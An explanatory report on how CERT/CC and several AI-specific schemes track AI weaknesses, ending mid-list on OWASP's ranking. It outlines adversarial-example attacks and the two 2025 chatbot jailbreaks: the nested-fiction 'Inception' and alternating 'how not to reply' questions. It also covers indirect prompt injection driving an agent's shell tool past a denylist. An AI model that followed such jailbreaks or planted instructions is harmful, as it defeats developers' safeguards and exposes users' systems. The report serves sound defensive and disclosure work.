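# How CERT/CC, MITRE ATLAS, AVID, OWASP, NIST and the AI Incident Database classify and track AI weaknesses

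## What CERT/CC does with an AI vulnerability, and what the other schemes record

A vulnerability is a set of conditions in a computer system that lets someone violate the system's security policy, for instance by reading files without permission. AI systems have these vulnerabilities because they are software, but they also fail in less familiar ways. A few altered pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and a sentence hidden in a web page can make a chatbot follow its author's instructions. Several organisations track these problems for different purposes.

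The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes reports from people who have found a vulnerability, contacts the companies whose products have it, and publishes advisories called Vulnerability Notes. It has coordinated disclosures since it was founded in 1988, according to *Why We Wrote This Guide*, a chapter of its handbook on coordinating disclosures. Five newer schemes deal specifically with AI: MITRE ATLAS, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, NIST AI 100-2 and the AI Incident Database.

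### From a report to a Vulnerability Note

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the affected vendors about a vulnerability and giving them time to respond before anyone publishes it. A vendor is whoever makes or supplies the product, and can be an open-source project as well as a company. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and who else to tell, which the finder keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

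A finder can report a vulnerability directly to the vendor, and CERT/CC recommends trying this. CERT/CC's help matters most when the vendor does not answer or when the same vulnerability affects many vendors' products. Finders report to CERT/CC through a form on its web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). According to the *VINCE* welcome page, the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the platform, and people can report with or without an account. Only account holders can follow the case afterwards, but they can open an account with a pseudonym and a throwaway email address.

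A new report is "pending" while CERT/CC staff check whether it is correct and decide whether to accept it. They can ask the reporter questions during this time. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the severity is low or because it lacks the time. If it accepts a report, the case becomes "open" and gets a tracking number that starts with VU#. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, "closed" can mean either that CERT/CC declined the report or that the case is finished. A reporter can ask CERT/CC to reconsider by adding new details or by pointing out that the vendor has become more or less cooperative.

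CERT/CC then tries to contact the vendor to find out whether the report describes a real vulnerability (and if not, why not), whether a recent or upcoming release already deals with it, and otherwise when a fix might be ready. The reporter, vendors and coordinators talk in one shared thread on VINCE. CERT/CC moved to this arrangement because it is faster when several vendors are involved, and because the coordinator no longer has to relay every message.

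Each vendor declares itself Affected, Unaffected or Unknown, and can add a statement. Under the procedure in CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, both go to the coordinators for approval. CERT/CC reproduces the statement word for word, even when the vendor disputes the finding, and may print an addendum with it. If there is a patch, CERT/CC and the vendor try to get it privately to "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the affected component. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream vendors itself, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes anyway.

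The parties usually see a draft of the Note one to two weeks before publication. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*, the published Note includes a summary, technical details, remediation advice and a list of affected vendors, and most Notes result from this kind of private coordination.

The publication deadline puts pressure on vendors to respond. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability to the public 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. (Its instructions to vendors count from its first attempt to contact them, but the difference should be small because it forwards reports as soon as it practically can.) CERT/CC introduced the rule on 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). It publishes sooner if it has evidence of attacks, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

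CERT/CC defends its 45-day deadline against critics on both sides. It tells those who want a shorter deadline that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, so a tighter limit would not produce patches any faster. It tells those who want to keep quiet until a fix exists that researchers who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they must publish to make the vendor act. The policy does not oblige vendors to fix anything. CERT/CC also cannot hold the reporter to the timetable. It has the final say over its own Notes, but the information belongs to the reporter, who is free to publish at any time.

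### CVE IDs, CWE and the difference between a vulnerability and an incident

CERT/CC intends every eligible vulnerability it coordinates to have a CVE ID. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international naming programme that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs with government funding. Each ID identifies one vulnerability, so that a vendor's advisory and a customer's scanning tool can refer to the same thing. The programme authorises hundreds of organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign IDs, and many of them are vendors that do so for their own products. CERT/CC prefers to let these vendors assign the IDs. It assigns an ID itself when no affected vendor is an authority, when a vendor with that authority declines or is unable to assign one, or when a case involves many vendors and there is no time to settle which of them is responsible.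 The assigning organisation then writes a public record, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds its own entry.

A CVE ID identifies a vulnerability but doesn't indicate how urgent it is. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether anyone should fix it first. The forum was about AI tools that find vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, rather than vulnerabilities in AI, but the same people handle both kinds of report. Participants in a live poll reported sharply higher workloads and little relief from automation, though the poll reflects only the impressions of people who chose to attend. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security, who examined publication data, saw signs of recent growth and warned against trusting anecdotes. Still, CERT/CC can refuse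 a report if it lacks the resources to handle it, and a large volume of machine-found bugs probably makes it harder for an unusual or ambiguous AI case to get attention.

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. A CVE record can point to a CWE entry to indicate the vulnerability's root cause. Thousands of vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE ID, result from CWE-89, SQL injection, in which a program lets a user's input become part of a database command.

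A hypothetical example shows how these terms differ from two others. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads customers' email and can send files. An attacker emails a customer a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the latest contract, and the assistant forwards it.

- The vulnerability is in that product, in particular versions of it, and could get a CVE ID.
- The weakness is the general mistake of letting untrusted text reach a language model as if it were an instruction. CWE has an entry for it, CWE-1427.
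- The attack technique is what the attacker did, namely planting instructions where the model would read them. The usual name is indirect prompt injection.
- The incident is the loss of one customer's contract on one particular day.

Any of these can occur without some of the others. If a researcher reports the assistant's weakness before anyone abuses it, it is a vulnerability but has not caused an incident. A hiring model that turns away qualified women causes an incident without an attacker or, on the usual definition, a vulnerability. The broader term "flaw" covers both cases. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) contrasts the established procedure for security vulnerabilities with the reporting of harm from AI, which is ad hoc and has no structured process for algorithmic flaws.

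Researchers disagree about how much AI vulnerabilities differ from those in ordinary software. Some argue that attacks on AI models may need their own disclosure policies, because a model runs on probabilistic rules inferred from data rather than instructions written by a programmer. Others look only at the outcome, and see little difference between a database query and a prompt if either one leaks private data. A definition based on violations of security policy supports the second view, and it lets CERT/CC accept the email assistant case without new procedures. The first view matters more when someone has to fix the vulnerability, because a programmer can't remove a learned tendency by correcting a faulty line of code.

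Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at the SEI had already asked, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), what would change if machine-learning flaws received CVE IDs like other flaws. They considered the effects on six areas of vulnerability management, from discovery and report intake to disclosure and response. They observed that academics knew the algorithms' flaws well but had no clear line of communication to the people who deploy and run the systems. Spring and his co-authors thought CVE IDs might open one, and would introduce the researchers to the concerns of operational security. The paper is a thought experiment, so it gives reasons to expect a benefit but does not measure one.

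### The other five schemes

| Scheme | Who runs it | What one entry is | Question it helps a reader answer | Can outsiders submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | An attack technique, or a case study of an attack | How do attackers go about attacking AI systems? | Yes, case studies and incidents |
| AVID | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | A documented failure of a model, dataset or AI system | What has gone wrong with this model or system? | Yes |
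| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, a non-profit for software security | One of ten ranked categories of risk | What should developers of language-model applications worry about first? | Volunteers can help to draft the list; it does not take reports on single products |
| NIST AI 100-2 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology | A defined term or class of attack or defence | What do the words mean, and how do the attacks relate? | NIST takes comments on the text, not reports of single cases |
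| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | An event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, with the reports on it | What has actually happened? | Yes, subject to editors' review |

None of these schemes has a counterpart to the 45 days. NIST AI 100-2, the OWASP list and the techniques in ATLAS describe classes of problem, so there is no particular vendor to notify. MITRE does collect reports of real events through its AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched in October 2024 after work with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). The initiative provides rapid and protected exchange of information about attacks and accidents, but its purpose is to keep defenders better informed, not to get suppliers to repair their products.

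AVID and the AI Incident Database are more like CERT/CC, since their entries often name a product. But those entries document what someone has found or what has happened, and they can be published without any negotiation over a fix. *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, from the AI security company Preamble, advises the finder to report to the vendor, set a deadline, wait, and check the remedy, and it involves AVID only at public disclosure. This is one company's recommendation, not a rule of AVID's, but it leaves the finder to press the vendor for a fix, which only CERT/CC among the six organisations takes on as its job.

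### AI cases at CERT/CC

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) chartered the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in summer 2023 and had it partly working in August and fully in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The SEI announced the team publicly on 28 November, explaining that AI had created a new class of software techniques that could do things previously impossible and carried enormous risks (Software Engineering Institute, 2023). The team was to respond to threats and security incidents arising from AI and lead research on how to handle them. Its sponsors are in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, and its work leans towards defence and national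 security.

The Software Engineering Institute told people to report AI vulnerabilities through CERT/CC's existing form, not a separate one for AISIRT. The two teams were still sharing the work in July 2026, when Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* described how experts from both would review the AI flaw reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, a new reporting system.

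CERT/CC described its experience with such cases in an August 2024 white paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Allen Householder of CERT/CC had asked for guidance on how disclosure varies for AI that March in a GitHub post, *CVD for AI/ML* (ahouseholder, 2024), and he later suggested adding the white paper's content to CERT/CC's online material. CERT/CC's handbook now covers AI at some length. It starts from the premise that AI systems can have all the traditional problems of software, plus others that come from the training data, the training algorithm, the model, or the way people deploy and use the system.

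As a result, nearly every step from report to Note gets harder. According to CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, staff analysing an AI system can often see its inputs and outputs but not what happens between them, and sometimes the developers cannot either. Vendors new to the field are often unprepared for outside reports, and CERT/CC compares their reaction to the stages of grief. A product may be hard to update because it depends on one version of another supplier's model, and a developer may have built that model in using a form that nobody downstream can inspect. The big vulnerability databases, including CERT/CC's own, focus heavily on traditional computing. It is also not always clear what would count as fixing a vulnerability.

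The list reflects the judgement of practitioners, and not all of it is specific to AI. It grew out of CERT/CC's 2014 and 2015 study of internet-connected devices, and several items apply to a smart thermostat as well as to a language model. With the thermostat, though, it is clear what a repair would be, even if it means replacing the device.

A thermostat also has an identifiable manufacturer. CERT/CC had no such obvious party to contact about VU#425163, its 2020 Note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft inputs that make any such classifier misclassify. The researchers who first described gradient descent had not deployed the affected systems and could not fix them by publishing another paper. The developers who had deployed them were the right people to contact in principle, but CERT/CC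 could not identify them all, or even tell which products contained such a model. It concluded that the traditional approach to coordination, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit at least some AI problems.

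## The 2020 note on machine-learning classifiers, and the taxonomies of attacks

CERT/CC published VU#425163, its Note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, on 19 March 2020 and last revised it that June.

The formal statement concerns classification, in which a network assigns each input to one of several classes. The input, x, is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, and y is its label. The network is a function f, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are. Ideally, training would find the θ with the lowest expected loss, but this often takes too much computation, so developers use gradient descent to find values that are good enough. CERT/CC writes these as θ̂. The vulnerability is that an attacker can take a network trained this way and find a second input, x′, such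 that:

- x and x′ differ by less than a small amount, ε;
- f(θ̂, x) has the label y;
- f(θ̂, x′) has an arbitrarily different label, y′.

CERT/CC also calls ε arbitrary, which makes sense if ε is a limit chosen in advance, such as the largest change that a person would fail to notice. It can't mean that every change, however tiny, is enough to alter the label. A neural network's scores normally change smoothly with its input, so a photo that it labels by a clear margin will keep that label if the change is small enough. The Note gives no value for ε, so it doesn't tell the owner of a classifier how little an attacker would have to alter.

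Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on a fixed set of examples. An attacker who knows θ̂ can find x′ with a similar method, keeping the network fixed and adjusting the input step by step towards the wrong label. Attackers who know less can still succeed with more work, and CERT/CC put the effort in known cases at between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. Its examples include audio that a speech recogniser transcribes as whatever the attacker wants, and spectacle frames that make a face recogniser identify the wearer as someone else. In a demonstration on a closed road in March 2019, stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

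### Why the flaw fits badly into a Vulnerability Note

Several of the Note's standard fields are empty. CERT/CC listed and notified no vendors because the advisory does not describe any specific instance of the problem. The base severity score is 0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Under this system, an analyst rates how an attacker gets access and how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability, but all these ratings are blank in the Note. The score is 0 because the ratings are missing, not because anyone found the flaw harmless, but sorting Notes by score would still put this one at the bottom.

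CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers also train the network on inputs they have altered. This makes attacks much harder but not impossible. It also recommended surrounding the model with ordinary security measures, as with any other software. It warned against defences that only clean up the input or hide the gradient, because they fail against an attacker who knows about them.

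A patch can't correct what a network has learned. Each developer would have to retrain its own model, which would make it more resistant to attack but wouldn't repair it. CERT/CC also had trouble telling which products were affected, partly because vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use.

The 45-day deadline also had no purpose here, because researchers had been publishing attacks for years and there was nothing to keep secret while vendors prepared. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates attacks of this kind on spam filters to 2004 and an effective gradient-based method against neural networks to 2013.

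VU#425163 therefore describes a weakness, and is closer to a CWE entry such as SQL injection than to a CVE record. CERT/CC still had good reason to publish it, because a security advisory can reach the people who deploy classifiers. Its own database lacked the categories it needed, so CERT/CC borrowed them from a taxonomy by Kumar and colleagues. In that taxonomy, the flaw falls under "perturbation attacks" or, when the attacker alters a physical object, "adversarial examples in the physical domain".

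### The winter hat

NIST was already working on its own taxonomy. In October 2019 it had published a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269; Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. The draft drew on more than a dozen academic surveys and organised the subject into attacks, defences and consequences. Tabassi worked at NIST and her four co-authors at MITRE.

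April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of the SEI responded in January 2020 with *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, two months before Spring and VanHoudnos co-wrote the Note with two others. The paper's central argument is that a model is secure or insecure only relative to a security policy, which sets out what a particular system has to protect.

They illustrate this with a model that counts the people in a video and can save a small picture of each person. One organisation uses it at a door where people must present a badge and enter a PIN. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers in a queue so it can plan staffing.

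Suppose the model often misses people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because someone in a hat could slip in behind an authorised person. In the shop it only makes the count less accurate. That isn't a security problem, because anyone may enter and the shop's policy protects the customers' identities and access to the count, not the count's accuracy. The saved pictures violate the shop's privacy rules, but at the door they help with audits.

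The wearer's intentions do not affect this. Even if someone used published attack methods to design a hat to fool the model, the hat would still be only a robustness problem in the shop.

This is a good argument, and it causes some difficulty for VU#425163. An algorithm has no security policy until someone uses it, so on this view it can't yet have a vulnerability. CERT/CC partly allows for this by explaining in the Note that the impact depends on the model's purpose, but it still calls the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm".

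The SEI researchers also found the draft too academic. A working system has data to attack besides its training and test sets, including the benchmark data that operators use to check whether a deployed model still performs well. An attacker who tampers with that data could make a healthy model look worse, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model look healthy, so that its owner trusts bad results. The draft had no label for the second attack.

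They also objected that many definitions applied only to classifiers. For example, the draft defined poisoning as adding samples to the training data to cause misclassification, although an attacker can also poison a model that sorts unlabelled data into groups. Tabassi and colleagues had acknowledged that most research was about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and had briefly described consequences for other kinds of model. But a reader who looked up a single term in the glossary would not have seen this limitation.

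The last complaint was about vocabulary. Tabassi and colleagues used "attack" for a method, but security staff would call that a technique and use "attack" only for an actual assault on a system. "Poisoning" already had a meaning in network security. The draft also left out the term "security policy", on which the SEI argument depends.

### How far NIST AI 100-2 meets the objections

NIST withdrew NISTIR 8269 on 8 March 2023 and published the first draft of its replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), the same day (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). NIST approved the first final edition on 2 January 2024 but labelled it E2023 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). The March 2025 edition, E2025, keeps the title and adds authors from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute.

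E2025 classifies attacks by five features:

- **Type of system.** Predictive AI, such as a classifier, or generative AI, such as a chatbot.
- **Stage.** The attacker may interfere while the model is in training or after its deployment.
- **Goal.** An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results (an integrity violation) or extract private information. For generative AI there is also misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that a developer has put on harmful uses.
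- **Capabilities.** Examples are control over some of the training data, and permission to send the model queries.
- **Knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, in a black-box attack little or nothing, and in a grey-box attack something in between.

Each class of attack has an identifier. Evasion, in which someone alters the input to a trained model to change its answer, is NISTAML.022. A class can appear under several attacker goals. Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, comes under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because an attacker can use it for any of them.

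Of the complaints in the 2020 note, E2025 best addresses the one about classifiers. It has a whole chapter on generative AI, and its chapter on predictive AI includes poisoning attacks on regression, which predicts numbers, and on clustering, which groups unlabelled data. NISTIR 8269 had defined ensemble learning as a way of combining classifiers, and the SEI researchers objected that it works for other models too. E2025 now defines it as combining the predictions of several models of any kind. However, E2025 still describes evasion in terms of changing an input's class.

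Vassilev and colleagues partly answer the complaint that the taxonomy was too academic by discussing supply chains, agents and attacks outside the laboratory. They cite an investigation of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation that dominates the academic literature. The sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, so it can't show how common the sophisticated attacks are. It does suggest that attackers often have easier options than calculating an x′ within ε of x. But E2025 still has no class for tampering with a deployed model's benchmark data.

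NIST has moved closer to standard security usage in how it defines "availability", but further from it in how it defines "privacy". NISTIR 8269, the 2019 draft, treated a loss of accuracy as a possible loss of availability. E2025 defines an availability attack as one that disrupts timely and reliable access to a service, which is close to the standard security definition that the SEI researchers had recommended. The 2019 draft also made privacy a kind of confidentiality, which the SEI researchers thought too narrow. In E2025 privacy is the broader category and includes the theft of a company's model. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that security taxonomies more often use "confidentiality" and say they are following the usage of machine-learning researchers.

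E2025 does not resolve the problem of the winter hat. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives. A specially designed hat would therefore count as an attack in the shop as well as at the door. An ordinary hat worn without intent to interfere would not count even at the door, although it would leave the same gap in security. E2025 leaves out failures that occur without an adversary. It also makes no recommendations about how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use, and whoever deploys the model has to supply the security policy.

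### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, dated 23 October 2020. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* credits it to MITRE, working with Microsoft and contributors from industry and universities. Neither that article nor MITRE's (2021) release notes announcing the ATLAS website attributes any part of it to CERT/CC. The SEI researchers had urged NIST to describe attackers' behaviour in terms of tactics and techniques, as ATLAS does. This similarity does not show that they influenced ATLAS, since MITRE already used those terms in ATT&CK, its catalogue of how attackers break into computer networks.

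MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, in June 2021. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Mitigations are measures that can stop a technique from working, and case studies describe how techniques are combined in a particular attack.

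CyberDefenders describes one such case from 2020. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy and found inputs the copy handled wrongly. It then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Sending the queries falls under the tactic AI Model Access, while building and testing the copy falls under AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation for the attack on the model.

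Of the 16 tactics in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, only those two have no counterpart in ATT&CK. The other 14 correspond to stages of an ordinary intrusion, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The May release had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). CyberDefenders counts about 170 including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies, and EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, also lists 35 mitigations. Some summaries call all 170 "techniques", so the figures can seem to disagree. Earlier counts come from the 2021 release notes and MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

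| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

Much of the recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project MITRE started in 2024 and ran with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with particular attention to language models and agents. MITRE now issues updates monthly. The rising counts reflect how much contributors have documented and are a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

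MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as drawing on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. In one case study, attackers fooled the face recognition system of a foreign tax authority, leading to losses of over $77 million. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in others, researchers evaded malware detectors to prove that it was possible. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity level to show how strong the evidence is. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" is the middle level, and "Realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident.

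### The 2020 flaw in both taxonomies

Under NIST AI 100-2, an attack that uses the flaw in VU#425163 is an evasion attack on predictive AI. It happens after deployment and aims for an integrity violation. If the attacker can only send queries and see the answers, the attack is black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, use it to find an altered input, and try that input on the real model.

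NIST's taxonomy covers defences in much more detail than the Note does. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification promising. Randomised smoothing takes the most likely answer over many noisy versions of an input, and can guarantee that changes below a certain size will not alter the answer. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a network's outputs. Adversarial training and smoothing tend to reduce accuracy, and verification takes a lot of computation. Many other defences have failed, including 13 that one group of researchers defeated in a single study. CERT/CC's 2020 judgement that there was no specific practical solution had therefore held up well five years later.

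ATLAS divides the same attack between two techniques. *Craft Adversarial Data* covers preparing the altered input, whether by optimisation, by transfer from another model or by hand, and *Evade AI Model* covers using it against the target. According to PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS data, Evade AI Model can serve three tactics: Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. An intruder might fool a face scanner to get into a system, or disguise malware from a detector once inside. Treating the misclassification as one step in a longer attack gives defenders other points at which to stop it. But ATLAS is organised around what attackers do, and a developer who wants to know why gradient descent leaves networks open to such inputs will learn more from NIST.

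PromptRiskDB lists the maturity of Evade AI Model as "Realized", which could mislead someone assessing the 2020 flaw because the technique also includes deepfakes. A fake video of a face need not be within a small ε of any genuine one. NIST's real-world examples of evasion are similarly broad, and include a man who wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. These cases show that criminals fool classifiers, but not that they use the tiny calculated changes in CERT/CC's formal statement.

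Neither taxonomy records which products are affected. A hospital that buys an image classifier could use NIST AI 100-2 to decide what to ask the supplier about training, and ATLAS to plan a test attack. It would still have to question the supplier and run the attack itself to find out whether its system is at risk.

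## A chatbot jailbreak and an agent flaw: the 2025 and 2026 notes

CERT/CC could not name any affected product in its 2020 Note on classifiers, but it could in two later Notes. VU#667211 concerns chatbots, and VU#431821 concerns a framework for building AI agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out tasks with software tools. Only the flaw in the agent framework has a CVE ID.

### Two jailbreaks and eight services

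A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. CERT/CC published VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, on 25 April 2025. It covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording.

In the first jailbreak, "Inception", the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the chatbot stops applying its safety rules. CERT/CC lists eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. In the second, the user asks how the chatbot should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden questions and ordinary ones. It worked on all of these services except Meta AI.

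CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own. It was more concerned that both worked on so many systems. It took this as evidence of a systemic weakness but did not identify a shared cause.

| Vendor | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Days until publication | Status for "Inception" | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Not affected | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown | None |
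| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April 2025 | 17 | Unknown | None |

Microsoft has no entry among the vendors, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services.

The six companies without statements may still have responded to CERT/CC. Elsewhere in the Note, CERT/CC reports that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. CERT/CC's January Note on another jailbreak, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, but OpenAI's entry on the same page also has no statement. The entries probably show only what vendors submitted through VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform.

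DeepSeek replied on 27 March. The example it received apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections. The Note therefore gives DeepSeek the status "Not affected", although it also lists DeepSeek's chatbot as affected. Both entries can be right if a successful jailbreak does not always count as a vulnerability.

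### The command filter in MS-Agent

On 2 March 2026, CERT/CC published VU#431821 about MS-Agent, a ModelScope framework with a Shell tool that lets an agent run commands on the computer's operating system. According to CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), a function named check_safe() first compares each command with a denylist, a set of forbidden patterns. This defence is fragile because the same command can be written in many ways, and the patterns don't match all of them.

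The attack starts with prompt injection, as in the earlier example of the email assistant. The attacker puts instructions in material the agent will read, such as code to analyse or a document to summarise. The model follows them and sends a command to the Shell tool. If the command gets past check_safe(), it runs with all of MS-Agent's permissions. The attacker could then change system files, steal data or move on to other machines.

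CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January and published its note 46 days later, without a patch or statement from the vendor. It advised users to let MS-Agent read only content they trust or have checked, and to run such agents in a sandbox or with as few permissions as possible. It also recommended replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist, which permits only the commands on it. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, still listed 17 affected releases and no fixed one. OSV generates the entry from the CVE record, so the entry could lack a fix that nobody has added to that record.

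### Why only one of them has a CVE ID

CERT/CC assigned CVE-2026-2256 to the MS-Agent flaw itself. The record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, lists the vendor, the product and the affected versions, which are all those up to v1.6.0rc1. Users can check whether their version is affected, and ModelScope could repair the filter. After the repair, the model might still follow planted instructions, but it could no longer use the Shell tool to run whatever commands an attacker wanted.

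VU#667211 lists no CVE ID. CERT/CC tracked the two jailbreaks under its own numbers, VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2. The Note gives no version numbers, but they would not help users much, because the companies run these chatbots on their own servers and can change them at any time. As with the classifiers, there is no faulty function to correct, and a company that trains its model to refuse one wording may find that another still works.

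It is also debatable whether a jailbreak violates a *security* policy. OpenAI assigns CVE IDs for its own products and limits them to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report them through other channels. It also generally does not reserve IDs for problems on its own servers, so a ChatGPT jailbreak falls outside the policy for both reasons. OpenAI published this policy seven months after VU#667211, so it can't explain why the 2025 jailbreaks have no ID, but it makes an ID unlikely for similar cases now.

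Others in the industry make a similar distinction, as in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. A working group on AI told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The group's draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE IDs covers prompt injection, among other topics.

CERT/CC uses the word "vulnerability" more broadly, and its January 2025 Note applies it to the ChatGPT jailbreak. This is defensible, because if a company forbids its chatbot to explain how to make weapons, someone who gets the explanation has broken a rule that the company set for safety reasons. But a CVE ID is mainly useful for finding and updating affected software, which the customers of an online chatbot can't do. Without a CVE ID, they do lack a common name for the problem, which would make it easier to check whether a jailbreak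 from one year still works the next.

Many vendors have no clear policy on such reports. Of the 264 AI vendors covered in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

### CWE-1427 and the choice of label

The MS-Agent flaw fits the CVE system, but CERT/CC and CISA classified it differently. CERT/CC chose CWE-94, code injection, and CISA chose CWE-77, command injection. Neither chose CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, which MITRE added in November 2024 as a narrower type of CWE-77.

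MITRE's *CWE-1427* applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from telling the user's input apart from the developer's directives. MITRE warns that another entry may be better if the main problem is jailbreaking or if the product trusted third-party content it should not have, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. CWE-1427 is therefore a doubtful label for the 2025 jailbreaks, and it may not fit an assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in an email either.

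MITRE also has CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check a generative model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. That describes check_safe() well. It might also cover a chatbot service that lets forbidden answers through, since the definition mentions content policy.

A flaw in another agent, MoviePilot, shows how much a record depends on who writes it. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or in the data attached to a torrent and make the agent run commands that get past a denylist. The security company VulnCheck labelled this flaw CWE-1427 in October 2026, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, and gave it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. CISA gave the MS-Agent flaw 6.5, rating its effect on confidentiality and integrity as low and on availability as none. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run arbitrary commands.

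A search for CWE-1427 would find MoviePilot but miss MS-Agent. It would find few other records, since CIRCL's *CWE-1427* listed 29 CVE records in November 2026.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023. The current edition is dated 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the ranking is:

1. Prompt injection
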